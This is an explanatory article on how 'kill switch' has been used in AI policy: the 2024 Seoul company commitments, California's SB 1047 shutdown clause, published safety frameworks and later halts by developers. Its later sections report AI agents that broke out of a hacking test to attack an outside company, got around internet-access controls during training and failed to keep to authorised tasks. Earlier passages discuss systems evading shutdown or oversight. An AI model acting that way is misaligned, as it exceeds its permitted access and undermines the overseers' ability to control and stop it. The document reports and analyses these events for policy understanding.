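# The "kill switch" in AI policy debates, 2023 to 2025

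## What does "kill switch" mean in AI policy, and where did the phrase come from?

In engineering, a kill switch is a control that stops a machine at once, usually in an emergency. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), politicians, companies and journalists have used the phrase more loosely, for almost any measure that would let somebody stop an AI system. Between 2023 and 2025 these measures included a promise by companies not to build certain models, a legal duty to be able to switch models off, a power for governments to order a stop, a stop button for the person supervising a machine, and a remote lock on computer chips.

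Two events in 2024 made the phrase prominent. In May, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments about models they might build or release, and newspapers reported these commitments as a kill switch. Later that year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have legally required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of models already in training or in use.

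### What there is to switch off

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting one word after another. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described such a model to American senators in July 2023 as essentially a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, 2023). Training makes quintillions or more small adjustments to those parameters, gradually improving the circuit's performance on a vast body of data. He put the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, at 175 billion parameters and several hundred billion words of training text. Further rounds of training then make the model behave like a conversation partner and steer it away from improper answers.

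Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights. They stay fixed once training ends, and the model is then a file. Stored at two bytes per weight, a common format, a model with 175 billion weights takes up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Training an AI model and running it are separate activities. Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI* (May 2023) describes a single supercomputer the company built near Des Moines, Iowa, to train OpenAI's models, with more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. Running a finished model for the public also takes datacenters full of chips (in several countries for OpenAI's GPT-4), but it does not need the same specialised installation. The provider loads the model's weights onto many machines, and each machine or group of machines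 answers users from its own copy.

"Turning off" a model can mean several things. An engineer can halt a training run, which leaves a half-trained model in storage. A provider can end the running copies, which is technically much like closing any other program, but the file of weights remains and can be loaded again. Turning off a model can also mean deleting its weights, which is final only if no other copy exists.

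Whether a model can be shut down therefore depends more on who holds copies of its weights than on any button. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, and users reach it over the internet. Microsoft sold access to GPT-4 this way. A customer's software sends a prompt through an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests between programs, and gets back an answer, but the customer never receives the weights. If the provider closes the channel, everyone who depends on it loses the service.

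When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot cut off access. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, testified at the same hearing as Russell (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He told the senators that training a large model might cost a hundred million dollars, but that someone who starts from published weights can tune the model for a new purpose, such as trolling, very cheaply. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, gave the example of a group that had modified Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator, to produce sexual images of people without their consent.

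Some models fall between closed and open. In early 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and the weights leaked online within weeks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned the same hearing that states or criminals might steal a model. A leak or theft puts copies of a closed model in other people's hands, as publication does with an open one, except that the developer may not know where the copies went.

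### Six things under one name

The table sorts the uses of "kill switch" by who acts, what stops, and when.

| Meaning | Who acts | What stops | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional halt | The developer | Its own development or release of a model | In advance, if the developer cannot bring the model's risks below a set level |
| Shutdown capability | The developer | Training runs and running copies under its control | When the developer chooses to use the capability, or a law obliges it to |
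| Shutdown order | A government body | A developer's model, in whole or in part | Once the body finds that a legal ground exists |
| Operator's stop control | The person supervising one AI system at work | That one system | When it malfunctions or its behaviour looks wrong |
| Chip-level disabling | Whoever holds the remote control, such as a chip maker or a government | The chips, and everything running on them | For example, after chips reach a forbidden buyer |
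| The popular image | Somebody standing at a button or a plug | "The AI", everywhere | When it turns on people |

The Seoul promise belongs in the first row and the SB 1047 clause mainly in the second. The European Union's AI Act provides for a stop control for the people who oversee high-risk systems, and American debates over exported chips produced proposals that belong in the fifth row.

The measures in these rows would have very different effects if, for example, a company discovered that criminals were using its hosted model to break into hospital networks. A conditional halt would come too late for this model, though it might keep a more dangerous successor off the market. A shutdown capability would let the company end the service that afternoon, provided it already knew which machines ran the model and which business partners had copies. A shutdown order would matter if the company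 hesitated or refused. Hospital staff may have a stop control on an AI system that schedules their operating theatres, but using it would not stop the break-ins. Chip-level disabling would work only on chips built with the feature, and it would also stop everything else running on them. Nobody has the kind of switch described in the last row.

A shutdown order is easy to confuse with a shutdown capability. The order depends on the capability, since an agency that orders a developer to stop every copy of a model achieves little if the developer cannot find them. But a company may have excellent shutdown procedures even if no law lets anyone make it use them. Legislation could separately require developers to build the capability, let an agency order its use, or require its automatic use when a defined event occurs. Russell proposed the last of these to the Senate in 2023.

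### Factory machines, the internet and stolen phones

The phrase had associations long before it reached AI, the most literal of them with machinery. Factory machines have emergency stops, typically a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background within reach of the worker. The international standard for them, ISO 13850, requires the stop to override the machine's other functions. The machine can lose power immediately, or it can brake under power and lose it once it is at rest, because a sudden loss of power is sometimes more dangerous. The standard allows the button to supplement guards and other protective measures but not to replace them. Emergency stops work because the machine is in one place with a person near it, and because standing still is usually safe.

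In American politics the phrase took on a very different meaning in 2010. That June, Senators Joseph Lieberman (independent), Susan Collins (Republican) and Tom Carper (Democrat) introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. The bill would have let the president declare a "national cyber emergency". A new cybersecurity centre in the Department of Homeland Security would then have directed the owners of designated critical infrastructure, such as power or communications networks, to take emergency measures. Those measures had to be the least disruptive ones feasible and would have lapsed after thirty days unless the government renewed them.

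Opponents called this the "internet kill switch". The phrase exaggerated the bill's text, which did not provide for a device that could turn off the internet or mention turning it off. But the bill did not ban cutting off parts of the network outright, and civil liberties groups reasonably wrote to the sponsors asking for tighter limits on the emergency power.

The sponsors answered that the president already had a broader power. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, and the senators argued that their bill's narrower, time-limited measures would make presidents less likely to use it. Lieberman weakened his own case when he said in a CNN interview that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that the United States needed the same ability.

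In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut most of the country off from the internet during mass protests. The next month the three senators reintroduced their proposal as the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act, adding a clause that denied the president and any other federal official authority to shut down the internet. Neither version became law. The "kill switch" label had exaggerated what the first bill did, and it had also pushed the sponsors to add this limit. The dispute was about what the table calls a shutdown order.

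A California smartphone law gave "kill switch" a friendlier meaning: a feature that lets owners lock the essential functions of a lost or stolen phone. Phone theft was widespread, and prosecutors in San Francisco and New York campaigned for a way to make stolen phones worthless. SB 962, by State Senator Mark Leno, became law in August 2014 and required the feature on smartphones made from July 2015 on and sold in California. The statute calls it a "technological solution", but nearly everyone else called it a kill switch. The lock has to survive a reset of the phone, and the owner has to be able to reverse it.

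With this kind of kill switch, the owner disables a single phone and can reverse the decision. The law still raised concerns similar to those of 2010. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill partly because others, including the police, might use the feature to disable phones. Under the statute, any government request to interrupt service this way is subject to California's existing limits on such interruptions. Before the AI debate, then, Americans had already heard "kill switch" used to describe both a consumer protection and government overreach.

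### 2023: a joke, a brake and a duty

The idea of a kill switch for AI predates 2023. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a mathematical paper on how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption, and the BBC reported it as a kill switch. The European Parliament used the phrase in its advice to designers in a 2017 resolution on robotics. These discussions were for specialists, but after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 the subject reached legislators and a much wider public. Three uses from 2023 show how differently people understood the idea.

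Microsoft made the first detailed proposal, on 25 May, for what it called "safety brakes". GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*, a news report on the launch in Washington, used the same term in its summary. Microsoft modeled the idea on elevator brakes. In its account, Elisha Otis cut the cable holding up his elevator in front of a crowd at the New York World's Fair in 1854. A new brake caught the car, and people who had thought elevators too dangerous began to trust them.

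The proposed brake would apply only to AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as electricity grids, water systems and city traffic. Government would define the class, and Microsoft suggested four features as a starting point for discussion: the system makes decisions affecting large networks, handles physical inputs and outputs, runs with some autonomy, and could cause harm on a large scale. Office software and customer service agents used by the same utilities would not be covered. Developers would have to build in the brake so that a system showing unintended behaviour could "disengage or deactivate", and operators would have to test it regularly.

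A second safeguard would require the AI system to run in a licensed datacenter, whose operator could intervene if the controls in the application failed. Together, the two safeguards form an operator's stop control with a backup. Using it would stop an AI system from running a power grid, for example, while the same underlying model could keep answering questions for everyone else.

Microsoft also raised the objection that a system more capable than its supervisors might work around the brake. In response, it cited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The center had examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and concluded that neither was capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. This finding applied only to the models of early 2023, and Microsoft accepted that testing would have to continue.

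Russell presented his version two months later, on 25 July, in his opening statement to the Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. Among four quick measures, he listed "a kill switch" that would have to be used once an AI system had hacked into other machines or begun to copy itself. The other three were a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and compulsory recall from the market for systems that break the rules.

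Russell's written testimony more formally calls the same idea a "termination obligation". Under it, providers must include a demonstrably effective way to shut a system down, and must use it when they detect certain conditions, such as self-replication. Russell credited the idea to the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, which he attributed to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington research group. Those guidelines have a broader trigger, requiring an institution to terminate its AI system if human control of it is no longer possible.

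Russell's duty differed from Microsoft's brake in three ways. It applied to AI systems in any setting. It left the provider no discretion once the trigger had occurred. And it extended to "any copies or derived active artefacts created by that system", because shutting down the original does not stop a program that has spread elsewhere. This wording covers copies that the AI system makes, but it is unclear whether it also covers copies that people download and run. Elsewhere in the testimony, he warned that the spread of open-source language models would make enforcement increasingly difficult. A year later, downloaded and modified copies were central to the fight over SB 1047.

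Russell distinguished the kill switch from recall. Recall had far more triggers, from defaming a real person to helping terrorists build biological weapons, and its purpose was partly economic. He told the senators that a company might go out of business if it had to withdraw its product until it could prove that the fault would never recur, so it would have a strong reason to understand its systems beforehand. The kill switch was for the rarer case of an AI system already acting on its own.

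The distinction was lost during the question period. Blumenthal reminded the witnesses that Russell had recommended an obligation to be able to terminate an AI system, added that Microsoft "called this requirement" safety brakes, and asked whether they would support it as a condition in testing and auditing. He was worried about an AI model spreading like a virus. Russell's duty covers that danger, but Microsoft's brake mostly does not, because it applies to systems that run grids and waterworks. Amodei agreed that the idea made a lot of sense, then described a third measure. He said that in the best case tests would catch a dangerous model before release, but because the tests would sometimes be wrong, there also had to be a way to recall or modify a model afterwards.

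Within a minute or two, speakers at the Senate Judiciary Committee had raised mandatory termination, a brake on infrastructure, a bar on release and a product recall, and everybody agreed, though to different things. This was understandable, since they were sketching principles for a law that did not exist. Blumenthal went on to mention that many consumers ignore recalls, a weakness he knew from his years as a state attorney general. This hardly matters for a hosted model, because the provider can stop serving the old version, but it matters a great deal for weights that people have downloaded to their own computers.

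Russell also had a plan for people who would ignore any such duty. He thought that policing the spread of software was essentially impossible, so he proposed using the hardware, which only a few companies can manufacture. Computers might check each program before running it and refuse those without an authorised signature or, better, a proof of safety. This resembles chip-level disabling, but the machine does the check itself, without a remote command.

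The third use was a joke that predated both proposals. In March 2023, a screenshot of a supposed OpenAI job listing for a "Killswitch Engineer" circulated on Twitter and Reddit. The job was in San Francisco and paid $300,000 to $500,000 a year. The hire would stand by the servers all day and, when given a code word, unplug them if "this thing turns on us". Applicants had to know how to unplug things and got bonus points for throwing a bucket of water on the servers. Longer copies of the screenshot added a race between the employee's reflexes and whatever the server was doing to neutralise him.

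At least one outlet took it for a real job. On 11 September, the technology news site Dataconomy (2023) presented the text as an OpenAI posting, without quoting anyone from the company, and cautioned readers that despite the humorous tone "the position holds real responsibilities". It added that the engineer would monitor performance metrics, weigh the ethical impact of the system's behaviour in real time, and be ready to act "within milliseconds", which is faster than any human can react.

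The parody works because it takes the popular image literally, with one employee, one room of servers and one plug. Microsoft's paper had already explained that GPT-4 was running in datacenters in several countries. Dataconomy noticed the mismatch between the simple job and its high stakes, and asked who at OpenAI would have the authority to decide that a model had become a threat. That was a fair question, even though the job ad was a joke.

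## What did AI companies promise in Seoul in May 2024?

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. The companies promised not to build or release certain models. The document did not require them to create a way of switching a model off, although several news outlets reported that they had agreed to a kill switch.

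### The text

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". Five concern the first outcome, risk management. The companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The other outcomes are accountability, which means giving staff the responsibility and resources to carry out the promises, and transparency, which means telling the public how that work is going. A company may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

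Each company also promised to publish a "safety framework" for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it, the company has to name thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The company should take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it chose the thresholds, and give examples of situations that would cross them. The thresholds may be based on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. The commitments themselves set no thresholds and do not list the dangers that count as severe.

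Newspapers focused on the last sentence of paragraph IV, in which the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep the risk below the thresholds. Earlier in the paragraph, they promise to develop and deploy a model further only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds.

Suppose a company decides that a model would exceed its risk threshold if it gave an amateur serious help in making a biological weapon, and its testers find during training that a new model can do this. The company may then train the model to refuse such requests, add filters that block dangerous answers, and guard the weights more closely. If it estimates that the remaining risk is below the threshold, it can carry on. It must leave the model unfinished or unreleased only if no available safeguard gets the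 risk that low. The company itself does the testing, chooses the safeguards and estimates the risk.

This is a conditional halt. The text does not call for a stop button, a procedure for ending running copies, or a record of who holds the weights, and it gives nobody outside the company the power to order a stop. It could be read somewhat more broadly, because the companies promise to assess risk across a model's whole life and to set out what they will do if a model "poses" risks above a threshold. A model already on the market can pose such risks. A company could therefore write withdrawal from service into its framework, as Anthropic did, but the commitments leave that choice to the company.

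The preamble also allows the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", provided that the companies explain the changes publicly.

### How it became a kill switch

The British government announced the agreement in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a press release with supporting quotations from 25 people. Neither the government nor anyone it quoted used the phrase "kill switch". Yoshua Bengio came closest when he welcomed the companies' commitments "to halt their models where they present extreme risks" until they could make them safe. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, spoke of "red lines".

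Thirteen of the 25 spoke for companies that had signed, and none of them mentioned halting anything. They praised shared standards, transparency and the flexibility to revise their approaches as the science advanced. Nick Clegg of Meta pointed to Llama 3, the company's latest open-weight model, which he called "open source", and said that wide access to the technology was essential. The government, by contrast, listed the promise not to develop or deploy among the three points at the top of its release.

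The phrase "kill switch" seems to have started with reporters. CNBC reported in its headline that day that tech giants had pledged safety commitments including a "kill switch". VCPost's *'Kill Switch' for AI to be Implemented by Tech Giants* (2024), which credits CNBC for its account of the pact, put the words in quotation marks without attributing them to any speaker. It reported that the companies "plan to implement" a switch that would halt development if they could not ensure that the risks were under control. None of these articles attributes the phrase to an official, though one may have used it in an unrecorded conversation.

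Sloan's (2024) Fortune article, *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*, had a headline about preventing "Terminator-style risks", but its text was more careful. Sloan explained that the "so-called kill switch" was a policy of halting development, quoted the sentence from paragraph IV, and warned that the agreement had no legal weight, did not define its thresholds, and would not apply to companies that had not signed. He described companies halting models that had passed a risk threshold, but left out that the agreement lets them continue if safeguards bring the risk back down.

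The next day the Indian news site Firstpost announced in a headline that Google, OpenAI and others were "to add a 'kill switch' to AI". The article itself, *AI Seoul Summit* (Das, 2024), again described a policy of halting development and noted that it lacked legal force. It seems to be based on Fortune's article, since both make the same points in much the same order and both call the industry's Frontier Model Forum the "Frontier Model Foundation". Fortune's headline was about companies agreeing to a switch, but Firstpost's was about companies installing one.

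The Associated Press described the pledge in stronger terms. Its reporter wrote that companies that cannot contain an extreme risk "will have to hit the kill switch" and stop developing or releasing the model, and also called this "pulling the plug" on cutting-edge systems. The passage appears in SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* and in Newsday (2024). Although "will have to" implies an obligation, the same story noted that AI companies had made "lofty-sounding but non-binding" commitments before. Other outlets did not use the metaphor. The Independent, for example, quoted the promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

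"Kill switch" was fair shorthand. Headlines are short, and "conditional commitment not to proceed" would have told most people very little. People also speak of killing a project when they mean cancelling it, and a company that cancels a model halfway through training does switch off a training run that may occupy thousands of chips. The reporters had picked out the one sentence, among eight paragraphs about assessments and governance, in which companies agreed to give something up. The articles mostly explained what the "switch" was, and someone who read to the fourth paragraph of Fortune's piece would have been reasonably well informed.

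The pledge was voluntary. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reported that four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley Park, six months earlier, to let governments test their models before release. It cited a Politico report that three of them had not yet given the promised access. Asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British technology ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

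The headline also hid who would decide when to halt. A kill switch suggests a person reacting to a visible emergency, but under the Seoul text each company defines for itself what counts as an emergency. Most companies had not yet done so on 21 May 2024, so nobody could have said then which model would trigger the halt.

The biggest difference between a kill switch and the Seoul promise is timing. People expect to use a kill switch once a machine is running and something has gone wrong. The Seoul promise applies mainly before a company finishes or releases a model. For an open-weight model, that is the only point at which the developer's decision can still prevent harm. A reader who pictured a switch might therefore have thought the promise stronger than it was for models already in use, and overlooked how much it could matter for models not yet published. The reference to Terminator added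 to the confusion by suggesting the purpose was to stop machines from rebelling. The press release gave misuse by "bad actors" as its example of a risk, and the frameworks that companies later published deal largely with people who might use AI to build biological weapons or mount cyberattacks.

### Who published a framework

The companies' deadline was the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Shortly before it, four more companies signed, bringing the total to twenty: Nvidia, the American chip maker; Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models; and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the additions on 7 February, the same day the UK government updated the signatory list in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

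METR tracks what the companies have published in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early 2025 version, from around the time of the Paris summit, has frameworks from eleven of the twenty companies, although xAI's was only a draft. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before Seoul. Seven companies had published nothing of the kind. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices, which METR counted separately.

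By December 2025, METR had added only Nvidia to its list of companies with frameworks. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI still had none, ten months after the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as defaulters, for a total of eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones. Most of the best-known American developers did publish frameworks, so the gap is smaller if signatories are weighted by the power of their models. It is still a poor result for a promise that required only publishing a document.

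No penalty followed. In July 2025 the junior minister Feryal Clark was asked in Parliament how the government would help ensure that the signatories honoured their commitments. She answered that it expected them "to stand by their agreements". She also mentioned continuing discussions between the developers and the government's AI Security Institute, but no consequence for a company that broke its commitments (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

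### What the frameworks say about halting

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published frameworks. METR found that nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. The table gives the main condition in each framework as of December 2025.

| Company | Halts development | Halts deployment | Condition |
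|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | If it can apply neither the required safeguards nor adequate interim ones, it withdraws the model, or deletes the weights where security is the problem. It also pauses training of equally capable models until its security is sufficient |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Halts development at the "Critical" capability level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its leadership makes the final decision on release and may accept remaining risk |
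| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Proceeds if it judges the risk acceptable |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Stops development if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario and it cannot mitigate the risk. Does not release a model that gives significant help towards one |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Restricts deployment if deployment safeguards fall short, and pauses development if security does |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Pauses both if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate |
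| Amazon | No | Yes | Does not deploy a model above a threshold until it has found adequate safeguards |
| xAI | No | Yes | Deploys if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK |
| Naver | No | Yes | Deploys only if safeguards have proved effective |
| Magic | Yes | No | Halts if its tests for dangerous abilities are not ready when a model passes set benchmarks. In the worst case, it also pauses until it has contained a dangerous ability |
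| Nvidia | Yes | No | Has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" |
| Cohere | No | No | None |

The Seoul pledge covers both developing and deploying a model, but only six of the twenty companies that signed it had a condition for halting each. Counting Google DeepMind among the six is generous, because its passage describes when the company will consider a risk acceptable and never directly commits it to stop. xAI has the most measurable conditions, but also perhaps the least demanding one, because a model could give dishonest answers in nearly half of the test cases and still qualify for release.

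Meta's condition for stopping development also covers only models that "uniquely" enable an attack. If another company's model already gives attackers the same help, the condition may never apply. It therefore becomes easier to add a model with a dangerous ability as more such models exist.

Anthropic's framework comes closest to what the headlines described. It provided for taking a model out of service and even deleting its weights. A reporter could reasonably have called that clause a kill switch, although it applied only to Anthropic and only Anthropic could invoke it.

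Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged the same twelve companies more severely. The researchers, from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management in AI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A framework that combined the companies' best practices would have scored 54 per cent. The criteria set a high standard because they come from industries with decades of experience, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be more or less than what they do.

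Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major decisions such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who had the final say. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The Seoul commitments called for thresholds that people could check, but many companies used words like "severe" and "acceptable", which readers can interpret differently. The researchers accept that some discretion is sensible while the science is young, but that discretion means an outsider could rarely show that a company should have paused and did not.

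By then, lawmakers had begun to give the frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act is closer to the Seoul sentence, because companies that sign it commit to keep developing or offering a model only if its risks to society at large are acceptable.

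### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic, the company with the most explicit halting clause, dropped it on 24 February 2026. Its original policy of September 2023 committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with two lists. One contains measures the company intends to take whatever its rivals do. The other contains measures it thinks the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

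Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses while others carry on with weaker safeguards, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

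Anthropic (2026) added two practical reasons in a post explaining the change. First, its thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected. For example, its models by then passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Second, a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards the old policy required at higher levels, such as protecting model weights against the most capable foreign intelligence services.

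The argument about competitors is a strong one, since a pause by one developer may add very little safety. But it was just as true in May 2024, and every company that signed in Seoul could make it. If they all do, none will halt. The promise in the Seoul text does not depend on what rivals do. Anthropic answers that outside bodies, ideally through national regulation, should judge whether developers have made an adequate case for safety. It also kept some commitments that apply when it is confident that other developers are taking the same precautions.

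Anthropic also changed the test it applies to its own models. It now publishes regular risk reports on whether it believes the risks of training or deploying its models "are justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". This test allows a company to accept a large risk for a large enough benefit, which the fixed limit in the Seoul sentence was meant to rule out. Anthropic followed the Seoul preamble by announcing the change and giving its reasons, but in substance it no longer promised what the sentence in paragraph IV required. It has since revised the policy four more times, most recently on 8 July according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

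### OpenAI actually stops

Within months another signatory, OpenAI, did halt work. In July 2026 a large group of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold until 28 August. Four days after restarting that run, OpenAI classed its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as having reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It began releasing the model two days later, with its most dangerous hacking abilities restricted.

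The next pause came in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By the end of the month it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

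The August pause looks much like a conditional halt, because OpenAI stopped, strengthened its safeguards and then resumed. The shelved release is even closer to the Seoul sentence, because OpenAI kept a model from the public when tests showed that it could not yet rely on the model's behaviour. Neither stop required a special device, since OpenAI controlled the models and its engineers only had to stop the work.

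But the training pauses came after agents had reached systems outside the company, and only the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra came before release. OpenAI itself decided when the danger was serious enough to stop, which work to pause, and when it was safe to start again.

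## What did the "full shutdown" clause in California's SB 1047 require?

In its final form, the "full shutdown" clause in SB 1047 required the developer of a very large model to be able to stop the copies it controlled, but not copies controlled by others. Earlier versions were much less clear on this point. The legislature amended the bill ten times, and some complaints about the clause concerned wording that was later removed. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Eight days later, the law firm Benesch told its clients in *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024) that the bill would require a "kill switch", a phrase the bill never used.

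### Which models the clause covered

The clause was written for "covered models," which the final text, the California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined as models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. The smallest computing cluster that the bill regulated could perform 10^20 operations per second, so it would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26, running nonstop at its theoretical maximum. In June 2024 an analysis by legislative staff, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence.

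A model could also become covered through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the thresholds for operations but not the dollar amounts, which would only have risen with inflation.

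The bill had a separate category, "covered model derivative," for other versions of a covered model. It included exact copies, copies with lighter fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. Because exact copies counted, most of the copies of a hosted model that answer users would have legally been derivatives, and a shutdown that left derivatives running would have stopped very little.

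### What a developer had to be able to do

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", put security protections in place, and write a safety plan.

Under the final text, a full shutdown had to stop any training run for a covered model, the finished model, and every derivative of it. The finished model and its derivatives were included only if they were "controlled by a developer".

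The developer therefore had to be able to halt a training run from the first day. The clause did not limit this to training "controlled by" the developer, but that made little difference because the bill defined the developer as whoever carries out the training. After training, the developer had to be able to shut down the original model and every copy it controlled. The definition covered only operation, so a developer did not have to delete the weights.

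The bill did not define "controlled", the word that determined which copies of a model a developer had to be able to shut down. A developer that runs its model on rented servers presumably controls those copies. The answer is less clear when a cloud company sells access to the model under a contract and keeps the weights on its own machines. The contract might let the developer demand a shutdown, but the cloud company's staff would have to carry it out. Earlier versions of the bill expressly included machines that someone else provided "by agreement", and the final one did not, so a court might have had to settle the question.

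A developer carrying out a shutdown also had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, meaning systems on which the state's safety, health or economy depends. This requirement entered the bill later in the summer, after the June text. An electricity company that relies on a hosted model to balance its network, for example, could have trouble doing so if the model were shut down during a heatwave. The requirement did not forbid a shutdown in such a case or set a limit on disruption. For instance, a developer could have complied by warning the company first or by shutting down its copy last.

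SB 1047 required a written safety plan, called a safety and security protocol, that described in detail when the developer would carry out a full shutdown. The developer chose those conditions, much as the companies in Seoul chose their own thresholds. But the bill also required the developer to follow its protocol, publish a redacted copy, show the full version to the state's attorney general on request and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. If a developer's protocol promised to shut down a model that began copying itself, failing to do so would have broken the law.

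For violations from 2026 onwards that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million. A developer that had never built a shutdown capability would not have faced these penalties until that failure caused harm or an imminent threat, though the attorney general could have asked a court to order it to comply.

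### The matching duty on computing clusters

The bill also covered operators of computing clusters, which developers often rent for training. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to be able to promptly shut down any resources training or running models under that customer's control.

A shutdown under this provision would have stopped the machines and whatever was running on them. The duty was broader than the developer's in one respect, since it extended to all the customer's models, not only covered ones. It would have enabled a second company to stop a dangerous training run if the developer could not or would not.

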